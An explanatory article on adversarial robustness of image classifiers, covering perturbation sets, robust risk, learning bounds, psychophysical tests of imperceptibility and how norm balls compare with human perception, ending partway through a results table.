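# Perturbation sets, human imperceptibility and the lack of a perfect attack oracle

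## What does it mean to be robust over a perturbation set?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "panda". An input's perturbation set is a specified collection of altered versions of that input. A classifier is adversarially robust over the set if it gives the correct label to every version in it, including any chosen to fool the classifier. For images, people usually have in mind the set of all versions that differ too slightly from the original for a human eye to notice. This set has no agreed mathematical definition, and researchers in the field spend much of their effort working out what they can still prove or measure without one.

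Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, they calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error. They then moved every value in the direction that would increase the error by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image encoding. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the result, showing a clean picture of a panda, the perturbation, and the altered picture, which the network classified as a gibbon. An altered input of this kind is called an adversarial example.

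Changes this small can matter because they add up across many inputs. If a linear unit has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the unit's output by εmn. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, an ε of 0.007 and an average weight magnitude of 0.01 produce a shift of more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

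### Robust loss and robust risk

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, Y = {0, 1} the set of labels, and h a classifier from X to Y. Write U(x) for the perturbation set of x: the altered versions of x on which h must still give x's correct label. The robust loss of h on a labelled example (x, y) is

$$\ell_U(h;(x,y)) = \sup_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}\{h(z) \neq y\}.$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when h mislabels z and 0 otherwise, so the supremum (here, simply the largest value) is 1 as soon as a single member of U(x) fools the classifier. One bad z among billions costs as much as a set full of them. The robust risk averages this loss over examples drawn from a distribution D:

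$$R_U(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sup_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}\{h(z) \neq y\}\right].$$

This is the probability that h errs on at least one member of a random example's perturbation set. If U(x) contains only x, it equals the ordinary error rate.

Testing a model on random noise does not measure its worst case over a perturbation set. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) distorted MNIST handwritten digits with noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial distortions about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. The damaging inputs are rare, so random sampling around an image mostly misses them.

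For example, suppose five equally likely points lie on a line, where 1, 2 and 4 have the label 0, and 6 and 9 have the label 1. Let h(z) be 1 if z ≥ 4.5 and 0 otherwise, and let U(x) be the interval from x − r to x + r, where r is the radius.

| Point x | Correct label | Distance to 4.5 | Loss, r = 0 | Loss, r = 1 | Loss, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
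| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Robust risk** | | | **0** | **0.2** | **0.4** |

The classifier labels every unaltered point correctly, but its robust risk at radius 2 is 0.4. Moving the threshold to 6.5 lowers the robust risk to 0.2 but makes the classifier mislabel the unaltered point 6. Every classifier faces this trade-off at radius 2, because the points 4 and 6 lie in each other's perturbation sets and have different labels. Any classifier that labels both correctly therefore has a robust loss of 1 on both. The definition applies x's label to every point in U(x), so perturbation sets that are too large require contradictory labels for the same point.

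### The inclusion rule

Suppose that V is another perturbation set, and that U(x) lies inside V(x) for every x. Any z in U(x) that fools h is also in V(x), so the robust loss over V is at least the robust loss over U on every example. Averaging keeps the inequality:

$$U(x) \subseteq V(x) \text{ for every } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_U(h) \le R_V(h).$$

This inclusion rule makes it useful to compute a proxy set in place of the intended one. If an inner proxy A and an outer proxy B satisfy A(x) ⊆ U(x) ⊆ B(x) for every x, then the true risk R_U(h) is bounded by R_A(h) ≤ R_U(h) ≤ R_B(h). In the example, if the intended radius is known only to be between 1 and 2, the classifier with its threshold at 4.5 must have a robust risk between 0.2 and 0.4. The difference between the two bounds is the probability of drawing an example x for which h is correct everywhere in A(x) but wrong somewhere in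 B(x).

An error inside the inner proxy is a real failure, since it also lies in the intended set. A guarantee over the outer proxy holds over the intended set, because the outer proxy contains it. An error inside the outer proxy but outside the inner one may or may not lie in the intended set, so it doesn't show whether the model is robust there.

A proxy that only partly overlaps the intended set gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true risk. With the threshold still at 4.5, using the interval of radius 1 as the proxy gives a risk of 0.2. If the intended changes are shifts to the right of up to 3, the points 2 and 4 both fail and the true risk is 0.4. If they are shifts to the left of up to 1.2, no point fails and the true risk is 0.

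### Membership, search and learning

The word "robust" conflates three tasks that differ considerably in difficulty. Membership means deciding, given x and z, whether z belongs to U(x). Search means taking a classifier and a labelled example and either finding a member of U(x) that the classifier gets wrong or establishing that none exists. A procedure that always succeeds at this is a perfect attack oracle. Learning means using examples to produce a classifier with low robust risk.

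All three are easy on the line. Checking membership takes one subtraction, and search only has to test the two ends of the interval, because a threshold classifier's output changes only once.

For images, checking whether a picture belongs to the perturbation set can be far easier than searching the set. Let U(x) contain every picture whose values each differ from those of x by at most 8 of 255 levels. A computer can check membership with one comparison per value. It cannot feasibly search the set by enumeration, because each of 150,528 values has up to 17 options and the number of candidates can run to more than 185,000 digits. Szegedy and colleagues called finding the nearest adversarial image exactly a hard problem and used an approximation. If U(x) is instead defined as every picture that looks the same as x to a person, even membership is uncertain.

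Practical attacks cover only some members of U(x), so they are a kind of inner proxy. The error rate measured with them is a lower bound on the robust risk, and a failed attack does not prove that the loss at x is 0.

Search also depends on membership, because an attacker needs to know whether a candidate lies in U(x). Montasser (2023) showed in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that, for linear classifiers, an efficient procedure for separating perturbations from non-perturbations is enough to build an efficient attack. He also showed that an approximate version of that procedure is necessary even to compute the robust loss. Learning relies on search, and therefore on membership as well.

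### How "imperceptible" entered the definition

Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", assumed that a tiny change to an image does not normally change what the image shows. To test whether this also holds for a network's labels, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image "ostrich". The search used no fixed perturbation set. The changes it found were imperceptible, but the optimisation did not require them to be.

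Goodfellow and colleagues capped the change to each pixel. They reasoned that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. That argument supports a very small cap. In the same paper, however, they allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, on the grounds that people can still read the digits easily. They used the same formula in both cases, although legibility is a much looser standard than invisibility.

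Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the perturbation set an explicit part of the problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted the set to capture "perceptual similarity between images", used a norm ball (all inputs within a fixed numerical distance of x) as a working choice, and left richer notions of similarity to later research.

Theorists instead let the perturbation set U be an arbitrary map from inputs to sets of inputs, usually requiring only that U(x) is never empty. A theorem that holds for every such map also holds for the set of changes humans can't perceive, whatever that set turns out to be. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) observed that the sets of real interest contain "natural" or imperceptible changes, and that researchers use simpler sets partly because training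 requires an explicit U. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) similarly criticizes methods confined to mathematically defined sets.

A theorem that holds for every perturbation set U may still require the learner to know U. Lechner, Pathak and Urner point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* that in many real settings the learner can't plausibly know the exact set.

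### Learning a robust classifier

Adversarial training is the usual practical way to learn a robust classifier. An attack alters the training examples, within the perturbation set, to fool the current classifier; the training algorithm adjusts the classifier to label the altered examples correctly; and the cycle repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and altered digits and cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues formulated the procedure as an inner maximisation that finds the worst alteration and an outer minimisation that fits the classifier to it. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The theoretical counterpart is the robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM), which picks the classifier in a class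 with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Adversarial training only approximates RERM, since the attack can miss errors. A classifier that is robust on the training sample may also fail to be robust on new examples, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) describes the observed overfitting as severe.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard framework for asking how many examples a learner needs. A class H of classifiers is PAC learnable if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, some finite sample size is enough for a learner to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the data. This is the realizable setting, which assumes that some classifier in H makes no errors. The agnostic setting drops that assumption and requires the learner's error to be within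 ε of the best classifier's error in H. Robust learning uses the same two definitions with robust risk in place of ordinary error. The five points with threshold classifiers are realizable at any radius below 1, because a threshold of 5 has zero robust risk. At radius 1 and above, the point 5 lies in the perturbation sets of both 4 and 6, so no threshold has zero robust risk and only the agnostic goal is possible.

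Learning a threshold on a line shows how such a guarantee arises. Suppose the learner places its threshold at the smallest training example with label 1. In the realizable setting, it can then err only on inputs between the true threshold and its own, where no training example fell. The chance that m independent examples all miss an interval of probability ε is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). So m = ln(1/δ)/ε examples suffice, or 60 when ε and δ are both 0.05.

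The same learner can fail badly on robust risk. Its threshold sits exactly on a training example, so it misclassifies that example after even the slightest shift to the left. Moving the threshold left by r, to the edge of the example's perturbation set, fixes this. Inputs with label 0 are still classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, because in the robustly realizable case the true threshold lies to the right of their perturbation sets, and the learner's threshold is never to the left of the true one. An input with label 1 can be misclassified only if it lies to the left of every training example with that label. The earlier calculation therefore still applies, and 60 examples are enough.

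Thresholds are easy to learn because they are inflexible. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures the flexibility of a class as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

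Finite VC dimension is still sufficient for robust learning over an arbitrary U, but RERM, the obvious method, can fail. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that there is a class of VC dimension 1, with a matching perturbation map, on which RERM and every other learner restricted to outputs from the class fail. Learners that combine several classifiers by vote are not restricted in this way. Montasser proved in August 2026 that, in the realizable setting, a majority vote over RERMs trained on random subsamples needs only linearly many examples in the VC dimension d. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same realizable rate, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, and an agnostic rate with ε² in the denominator. Both rates match those of ordinary learning up to constant factors, for every perturbation map.

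In the worst case over distributions, then, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. The difficulty is in the RERM, which both methods call as a ready-made subroutine. Running it requires knowing, for each candidate classifier and each training example, whether U(x) contains a point the classifier gets wrong. This assumes a fixed perturbation set and an exact search over it.

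## Can "indistinguishable to the human eye" be turned into an exact test?

If U(x) is the set of pictures that a person can't tell apart from x, deciding whether a picture belongs to it requires testing people. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, has standard methods for this. They turn "indistinguishable" into a repeatable test once the experimenter has fixed a threshold, the observers and the viewing conditions, though different choices produce different sets.

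### The threshold is a point on a curve

Asking people whether they see a difference is unreliable, because the answer depends on how sure they need to be before saying yes. A forced-choice trial avoids this problem. The experimenter shows x and an altered version z in random order, and the observer must pick the altered one, guessing if necessary. An observer who can't tell them apart will be right 50% of the time in the long run, however cautious they are.

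Repeating such trials with changes of many sizes produces the psychometric function, a curve that relates the size of the change to the proportion of correct answers. With two choices, it rises smoothly from 50% towards 100%. The just-noticeable difference is the size of change at which the curve reaches a chosen level, often 75%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. This threshold is a convention, because the curve has no jump there.

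Signal detection theory explains why the curve is smooth. It assumes that each viewing of a picture produces an internal response that varies from one viewing to the next. Let the responses to x and z follow normal distributions with means μ_x and μ_z and the same standard deviation σ. The observer's sensitivity to the difference, d-prime, is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_z - \mu_x}{\sigma}.$$

In a forced-choice trial the observer compares two responses. In units of σ, their difference has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the proportion of correct answers P is

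$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 50% corresponds to a d′ of 0, and 75% to a d′ of 0.95.

Suppose that an observer's d′ for a grey patch grows by 0.25 for each level of brightness, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The radius of the "indistinguishable" set then depends heavily on the chosen score:

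| Score at which a change counts as noticeable | d′ | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.7 levels |
| 60% | 0.36 | 1.4 levels |
| 75% | 0.95 | 3.8 levels |
| 90% | 1.81 | 7.2 levels |

The same eyes and the same patch give radii that differ by a factor of ten.

When observers judge one picture at a time, the formula becomes d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the share of altered pictures they call altered and F is the share of clean pictures they call altered. Detection rates are hard to interpret without F. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on models that process images and text, participants sorted 25 altered and 25 clean pictures. They flagged 42% of the altered ones when the attack could change values by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% at 8 levels. If H is 42%, d′ is 1.08 when viewers also flag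 10% of clean pictures, and 0 when they flag 42% of them. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell at 8 levels, so d′ dropped by more than it would have from the change in H alone.

Letting viewers decline to choose has a similar effect. *IAP* (2025), a study of small adversarial patches, showed 28 people with a machine-learning background pairs of clean and altered images and allowed the answer "both look clean". They correctly identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a competing method. The competing patches were clearly far easier to see, but viewers with a faint suspicion could still answer "both look clean", whereas in a forced choice guessing alone would have scored about 50%.

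### Each way of looking gives a different set

Let c stand for the viewing conditions, including who is looking, and τ for the chosen score. If P_c(x, z) is the probability that the observer correctly picks z as the altered picture, the test defines

$$U_{c,\tau}(x) = \{\, z : P_c(x,z) < \tau \,\}.$$

Raising τ never removes pictures from this set, so by the inclusion rule it never lowers the robust risk. Changing c can add or remove pictures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines the set by a perceptual distance and a perceptibility threshold, and notes that the threshold may differ between inputs.

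The result depends on the observer, because people differ in eyesight and practice. If nobody may be able to see the change, the allowed set is the intersection of the sets of changes each person cannot see, which can shrink but never grow as more people take part. The result also depends on the instructions. Before a detection survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants saw one clearly perturbed example and one minimally perturbed example, so they knew what to look for, unlike an ordinary viewer. People can even disagree about what a picture shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images between categories, such as frog and turtle, that different observers classify differently.

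The display determines how much light a one-level change in a pixel adds. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, observed that some of their perturbations took advantage of dark regions, where a small numerical change can look larger. A difference in shadow can be visible on a bright monitor in a dim room but not on a phone in sunlight.

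Viewing distance determines how much detail the eye can resolve. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used images 224 pixels wide that covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, or 37 pixels per degree. The finest stripes these images can hold are alternating light and dark columns one pixel wide, at about 19 cycles per degree. Good eyesight resolves up to roughly 60 cycles per degree, so the stripes blur into a uniform tone at a little over three times the original distance. A picture that differs from x only by those stripes can therefore be outside U(x) when viewed up close but inside it when viewed from farther away.

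A short exposure limits how much of an image a person can see sharply. Elsayed and colleagues seated people 61 cm from a screen and showed each image for about 63 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move to a second point. The image spanned 14.2 degrees, but sharp vision covers only about the central 5 degrees, so a person looking at the centre would see about a tenth of the image's area sharply. A fine change near a corner could therefore go unnoticed in this test but be obvious to someone who looks straight at it.

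The way the images are presented also affects the result. Laidlaw and colleagues showed one image for a second, a blank screen for 250 milliseconds and the other image for a second, then asked whether the two were the same. Even when the images were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time. Without the blank screen, a small change can appear as a flicker, which makes it much easier to see. When the images are side by side, viewers can look back and forth between them. A person who sees only z must compare it with a general idea of how photographs look. The right test therefore depends on the threat, because someone scrolling past a manipulated picture has no original to compare it with, while an investigator may have one.

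### The cost of one membership decision

Suppose a tester has fixed all the conditions and wants to know whether a particular z is strictly indistinguishable from x, meaning that the observer's true score is exactly 50%. The tester will reject z if the observed score is so far from 50% that chance alone would produce a gap that large in at most 5% of such experiments. The test is two-sided because an observer who reliably picks the wrong picture can also tell the two apart. The tester also wants an 80% probability of rejecting z if the true score is 55%.

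With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.55, the standard approximation for the number of trials is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.980 + 0.419}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% test and the 80% power. With the timing that Laidlaw and colleagues used, 780 trials for one pair of images take 29 minutes of display time alone. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two scores, so detecting a true score of 52% takes about 4,900 trials.

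With a more lenient threshold, obvious cases need few trials. About 29 are enough to tell a score of 75% from guessing. Cases near the threshold still require many trials, since telling 70% from 75% takes about 610.

No finite number of trials can show that z lies inside the strict set, although enough trials can show that it lies outside. If the observer gets exactly half of the 780 trials right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy still runs from 46.5% to 53.5%. The tester has to choose a margin that counts as close enough to 50%, so the result again depends on a convention.

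Collecting one answer each from 780 people avoids fatigue and keeps anyone from memorizing the pair, but it measures only the population average. If one person in ten always sees the change and the other nine always guess, the average is 55%. It is also 55% if every person has a 55% chance of answering correctly. Both cases break a rule that nobody may notice the change, but a rule about a typical viewer might distinguish between them.

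Researchers generally collect much less evidence about each pair. Laidlaw and colleagues collected 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. That is enough to estimate how visible a type of attack is on average, but not to decide whether a particular picture belongs to the set. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used perturbations with a Euclidean length of 5, which they judged to be below the threshold for noticing noise based on pilot data from a simple discrimination experiment.

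An attack would need many such decisions. Gaziv and colleagues used at least 200 optimisation steps to construct each perturbation. If people had to judge membership after every step, one image would take 156,000 trials, or 130 hours of observer time at three seconds per trial.

### Chains of indistinguishable pictures

Indistinguishability is not transitive. A person may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still easily tell A from C. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with 401 cups of coffee, in which the sugar increases in small steps from one cube to five. A drinker who prefers one cube to five will have no preference between neighbouring cups but will prefer the first cup to the last. Luce proposed the semiorder as a model of such judgements. In its simplest form, each item has a value on a scale, and a person can tell two items apart only if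 their values differ by more than a fixed amount.

A row of grey patches gives a visual version of the sorites, the ancient puzzle about when a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. The observer from the table has a just-noticeable difference of 3.8 brightness levels, the gap at which they score 75%. If 86 patches run from black (0) to white (255) in steps of 3 levels, this observer scores 70% on each neighbouring pair. That is below the 75% threshold, so each patch lies in the perturbation set of the one before it. But the observer scores 86% on patches two steps apart, and nobody confuses the black patch with the white one.

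Now suppose that a classifier h is robust at every patch. Call the patches g₀ to g₈₅. Since g₁ lies in U(g₀), h gives those two the same label, and since g₂ lies in U(g₁), the label carries over again. Repeating the step 85 times gives

$$h(g_0) = h(g_1) = \dots = h(g_{85}).$$

The classifier has to give black and white the same label.

Blending a photograph of a cat into one of a dog changes each pixel value by at most 255 levels, so it can be done in 32 equal steps of at most 8 levels each. If people can't see changes of that size, or if the perturbation set is the norm ball of radius 8, a classifier that is robust at every possible image must give every image the same label.

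Requiring robustness therefore makes sense only around inputs that the data distribution produces. The definition of robust risk already has this restriction, since it averages over examples drawn from D. D rarely produces images halfway between a cat and a dog, so the chain breaks. The requirement is still contradictory where the data themselves change gradually, for instance if photographs taken throughout an evening are labelled "day" or "night". Photographs on either side of the changeover then have overlapping perturbation sets, as the points 4 and 6 did on the line.

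The restriction leaves out the rest of image space, even where people have firm opinions about what they see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four classifiers that had undergone adversarial training against changes of up to 4 levels. They searched the output of an image generator for 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures where it disagreed with another classifier. The majority choice of the other viewers matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

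Part of this result follows from the design, because two models that always give opposite answers must average 50% agreement with people. The informative finding is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer measure of the general gap between models and people comes from 17 other robust classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These results don't contradict the models' robustness, because adversarial training constrains predictions only near natural images.

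### Can people be influenced by changes they don't notice?

The studies discussed so far test whether people can detect a change. Other experiments test whether alterations designed to fool networks also affect what people say a picture shows.

Elsayed and colleagues altered pixel values by 32 levels, enough for people to notice, and tested whether these perturbations misled 38 people who saw the images only briefly. They designed the perturbations using ten networks, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of peripheral vision. After each image, a quick series of high-contrast patterns cut short the participants' processing of it, and they chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the experimenters turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which preserved its strength but broke its alignment with the image.

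People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of between 4 and 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design and number of participants. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which neither available label was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. People chose the label favoured by the perturbation more often than chance. Blurring or general damage to the image would not produce that preference.

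With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original class. The experiment therefore shows that large, visible changes can mislead a hurried viewer, but not whether small changes can or whether people are misled under ordinary viewing conditions.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested both. They used changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and left two altered versions of the same photograph on the screen until the participant chose one. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

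- In one, a network-guided change made a photograph of, say, a cat more cat-like to the networks, and another change made it less so. Participants picked the more cat-like version.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- In the remaining one, the two versions carried perturbations towards two different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Participants picked the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others.

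In all three experiments, people favoured the version that the networks favoured, and the preference grew with the size of the change. It was statistically reliable even at 2 levels. At that size, in the experiment with two wrong classes, people chose in line with the perturbation 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

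That experiment is the most informative of the three because a difference in sharpness or damage alone can't explain its results. If people had just preferred the sharper version, they would have chosen it whatever the question, but their choices depended on whether they were looking for a cat or a truck.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that the agreement varied with the choice of images and response options. It fell close to chance once they controlled for these factors. They concluded that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This is a serious objection to the claim that people and networks see alike. It matters less for perceptibility, because a person who guesses correctly from a faint texture has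 still detected a difference between the pictures.

Gaziv and colleagues tested larger changes by asking 119 people to sort images into nine animal categories after viewing each for 200 milliseconds. In most tests, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a length of 30 changes each value by about 20 on a 0-to-255 scale, so these changes are not generally invisible. The researchers chose this range because random noise of the same length leaves human recognition largely intact.

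Perturbations guided by an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but those guided by an adversarially trained network were far more effective. At length 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

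Random noise thus understates the worst case for people, as it does for networks. If a perturbation set included every change up to the size at which random noise becomes harmful, it would contain pictures of one animal that most people take for another. A classifier would have to give those pictures their original label to count as robust.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

What the 52% result means depends on whether "imperceptible" means that people don't notice a change or that the change doesn't affect them. A score of 52% corresponds to a d′ of 0.07, far below the 0.95 of the usual just-noticeable difference. A viewer could notice nothing unusual in such a picture and still be slightly more likely to call it cat-like when forced to choose.

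The definition still works if "imperceptible" refers to the outcome of a specified test, with stated observers, viewing conditions, task and threshold. Under the usual threshold, a change that moves a forced choice from 50% to 52% then stays inside U(x). It is also still reasonable to give the changed image x's label, since people in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues made relatively few errors when they classified single images with changes of up to 16 levels. Two laboratories with different tests will obtain different sets, but each can specify its own. A jury that judges what a picture shows, rather than whether it has changed, is applying a different test.

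The definition fails if "imperceptible" means having no effect on human vision at all. This strict reading seems to need no arbitrary threshold, and it avoids the chain problem because two pictures that each produce exactly the same distribution of internal responses as x also produce the same distribution as each other. The same property puts it in conflict with the experiment on two wrong classes. If both altered versions had been strictly indistinguishable from the original, they would have been strictly indistinguishable from each other, and people's choices would have stayed at 50% whatever the question. They didn't, so for at least some of the images and participants, a change of 2 levels was already outside the strict set. That set contains only x itself and pictures whose differences from x the eye can't register, such as detail too fine to resolve. A classifier could be robust over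 it and still fail on changes that almost nobody would notice.

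## How closely do norm balls match what people cannot see?

Testing whether people can see a single alteration takes hundreds of trials, so researchers usually replace the test with a calculation. They treat the original image x and an altered version z as lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and they measure the difference between the lists with a norm. The norm ball of radius ε around x contains every z whose difference from x measures at most ε:

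$$B_p(x,\varepsilon) = \{\, z : \|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Four norms are common:

- ℓ₀ counts the values that differ. Mathematicians don't regard it as a true norm, but the field treats it as one.
- ℓ₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ₂ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The norms can disagree sharply about which of two changes is larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and three simple changes to such an image measure as follows:

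| Change | ℓ₀ | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 of 255 levels | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A full-height edge between black and white shifts by one pixel | 96 | 96 | 9.80 | 1 |

The first two changes have almost the same Euclidean length, although one spreads a faint texture over the whole picture and the other adds a white dot.

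*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives the customary ℓ∞ radii as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used both in 2017, without running a detection experiment to set them. Later researchers had good reason to keep them, because robustness scores are comparable only at the same radius. The MNIST radius allows visible changes, since it lets a black pixel become 76 levels lighter on a 0–255 scale.

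Norm balls are popular because membership is easy to check and projection is almost as easy. Projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ with a limit of 8 levels, projection turns changes of +12, −3 and +9 into +8, −3 and +8. For ℓ₂, it scales the whole change down until its length is ε.

Attacks that improve a perturbation step by step project it back into the ball after each step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten such steps per training image and trained their best model on 500 million images, for a total of about 5 billion projections.

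### Harmless changes outside the ball

The shifted edge in the table changes 96 values by 255 levels each, about 32 times the 8-level limit. Few viewers would notice the shift without the original image for comparison. An ℓ∞ ball would need a radius of 1 to include the shifted image, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

A small rotation or translation of a photograph can produce a large norm distance while barely changing how the photograph looks. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues fooled networks with rotations and translations alone. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter measured two of the resulting images in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), a dog classified as a cat and a horse classified as a truck. Both looked much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the Euclidean distance was at least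 15.83. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes are still vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

Jordan and colleagues tested how far training on the 8-level ball protects a CIFAR-10 network against changes of other kinds. Their spatial attacks could rotate an image by up to 7.5 degrees and shift it by up to 3.2 pixels, or warp it by moving each pixel separately by up to 1.6 pixels. The table gives the networks' accuracy:

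| Network | Unaltered images | 8-level changes | Rotation and shift | Warping | 8-level changes and warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 0% | 56.0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Trained on the 8-level ball | 81.3% | 38.1% | 58.9% | 14.0% | 5.4% |

Training on the ball raised accuracy on 8-level changes by 38 points, but by only 3 points on rotations and shifts.

It's less clear that all these spatial changes belong in the human set. A shift of 3.2 pixels is a tenth of the picture's width, and a viewer who can compare the two versions would probably see it. Jordan and colleagues used two computed measures of visual difference, LPIPS and SSIM, instead of asking people. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images, and SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

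By both measures, warping alone distorted the images more than 8-level changes alone. Combining them worked better than using either alone. Against a network trained on both kinds of attack, 8-level changes reduced accuracy to 36.1%. Adding a warp of at most 0.4 pixels reduced it to 22.8% and slightly lowered both measures of distortion. If the measures are right, an attacker who stays inside the norm ball misses attacks that are stronger and harder to see.

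Changes of colour and texture can also take an image outside the norm ball. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes both kinds of attack and a study in which 598 online workers saw an attacked image and its original for three seconds and chose the realistic one. They chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time when the attack changed its colours and 43.3% when it changed its texture, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a worker could see plainly that the colours differed and still not know which were real, so the result is relevant to viewers who have no original for comparison and doesn't show that people would fail a forced-choice test of detection.

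### Harmful changes inside the ball

A norm ball can also contain pictures that look different from the original, or even show something else. To test this, Sharif and colleagues had 399 people each label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw attacked images that the researchers had tried to keep looking like the originals, and a third saw images at about the same numerical distance from the originals that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as networks.

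| Norm and dataset | Typical distance | Unaltered | Attack on the network only | Attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
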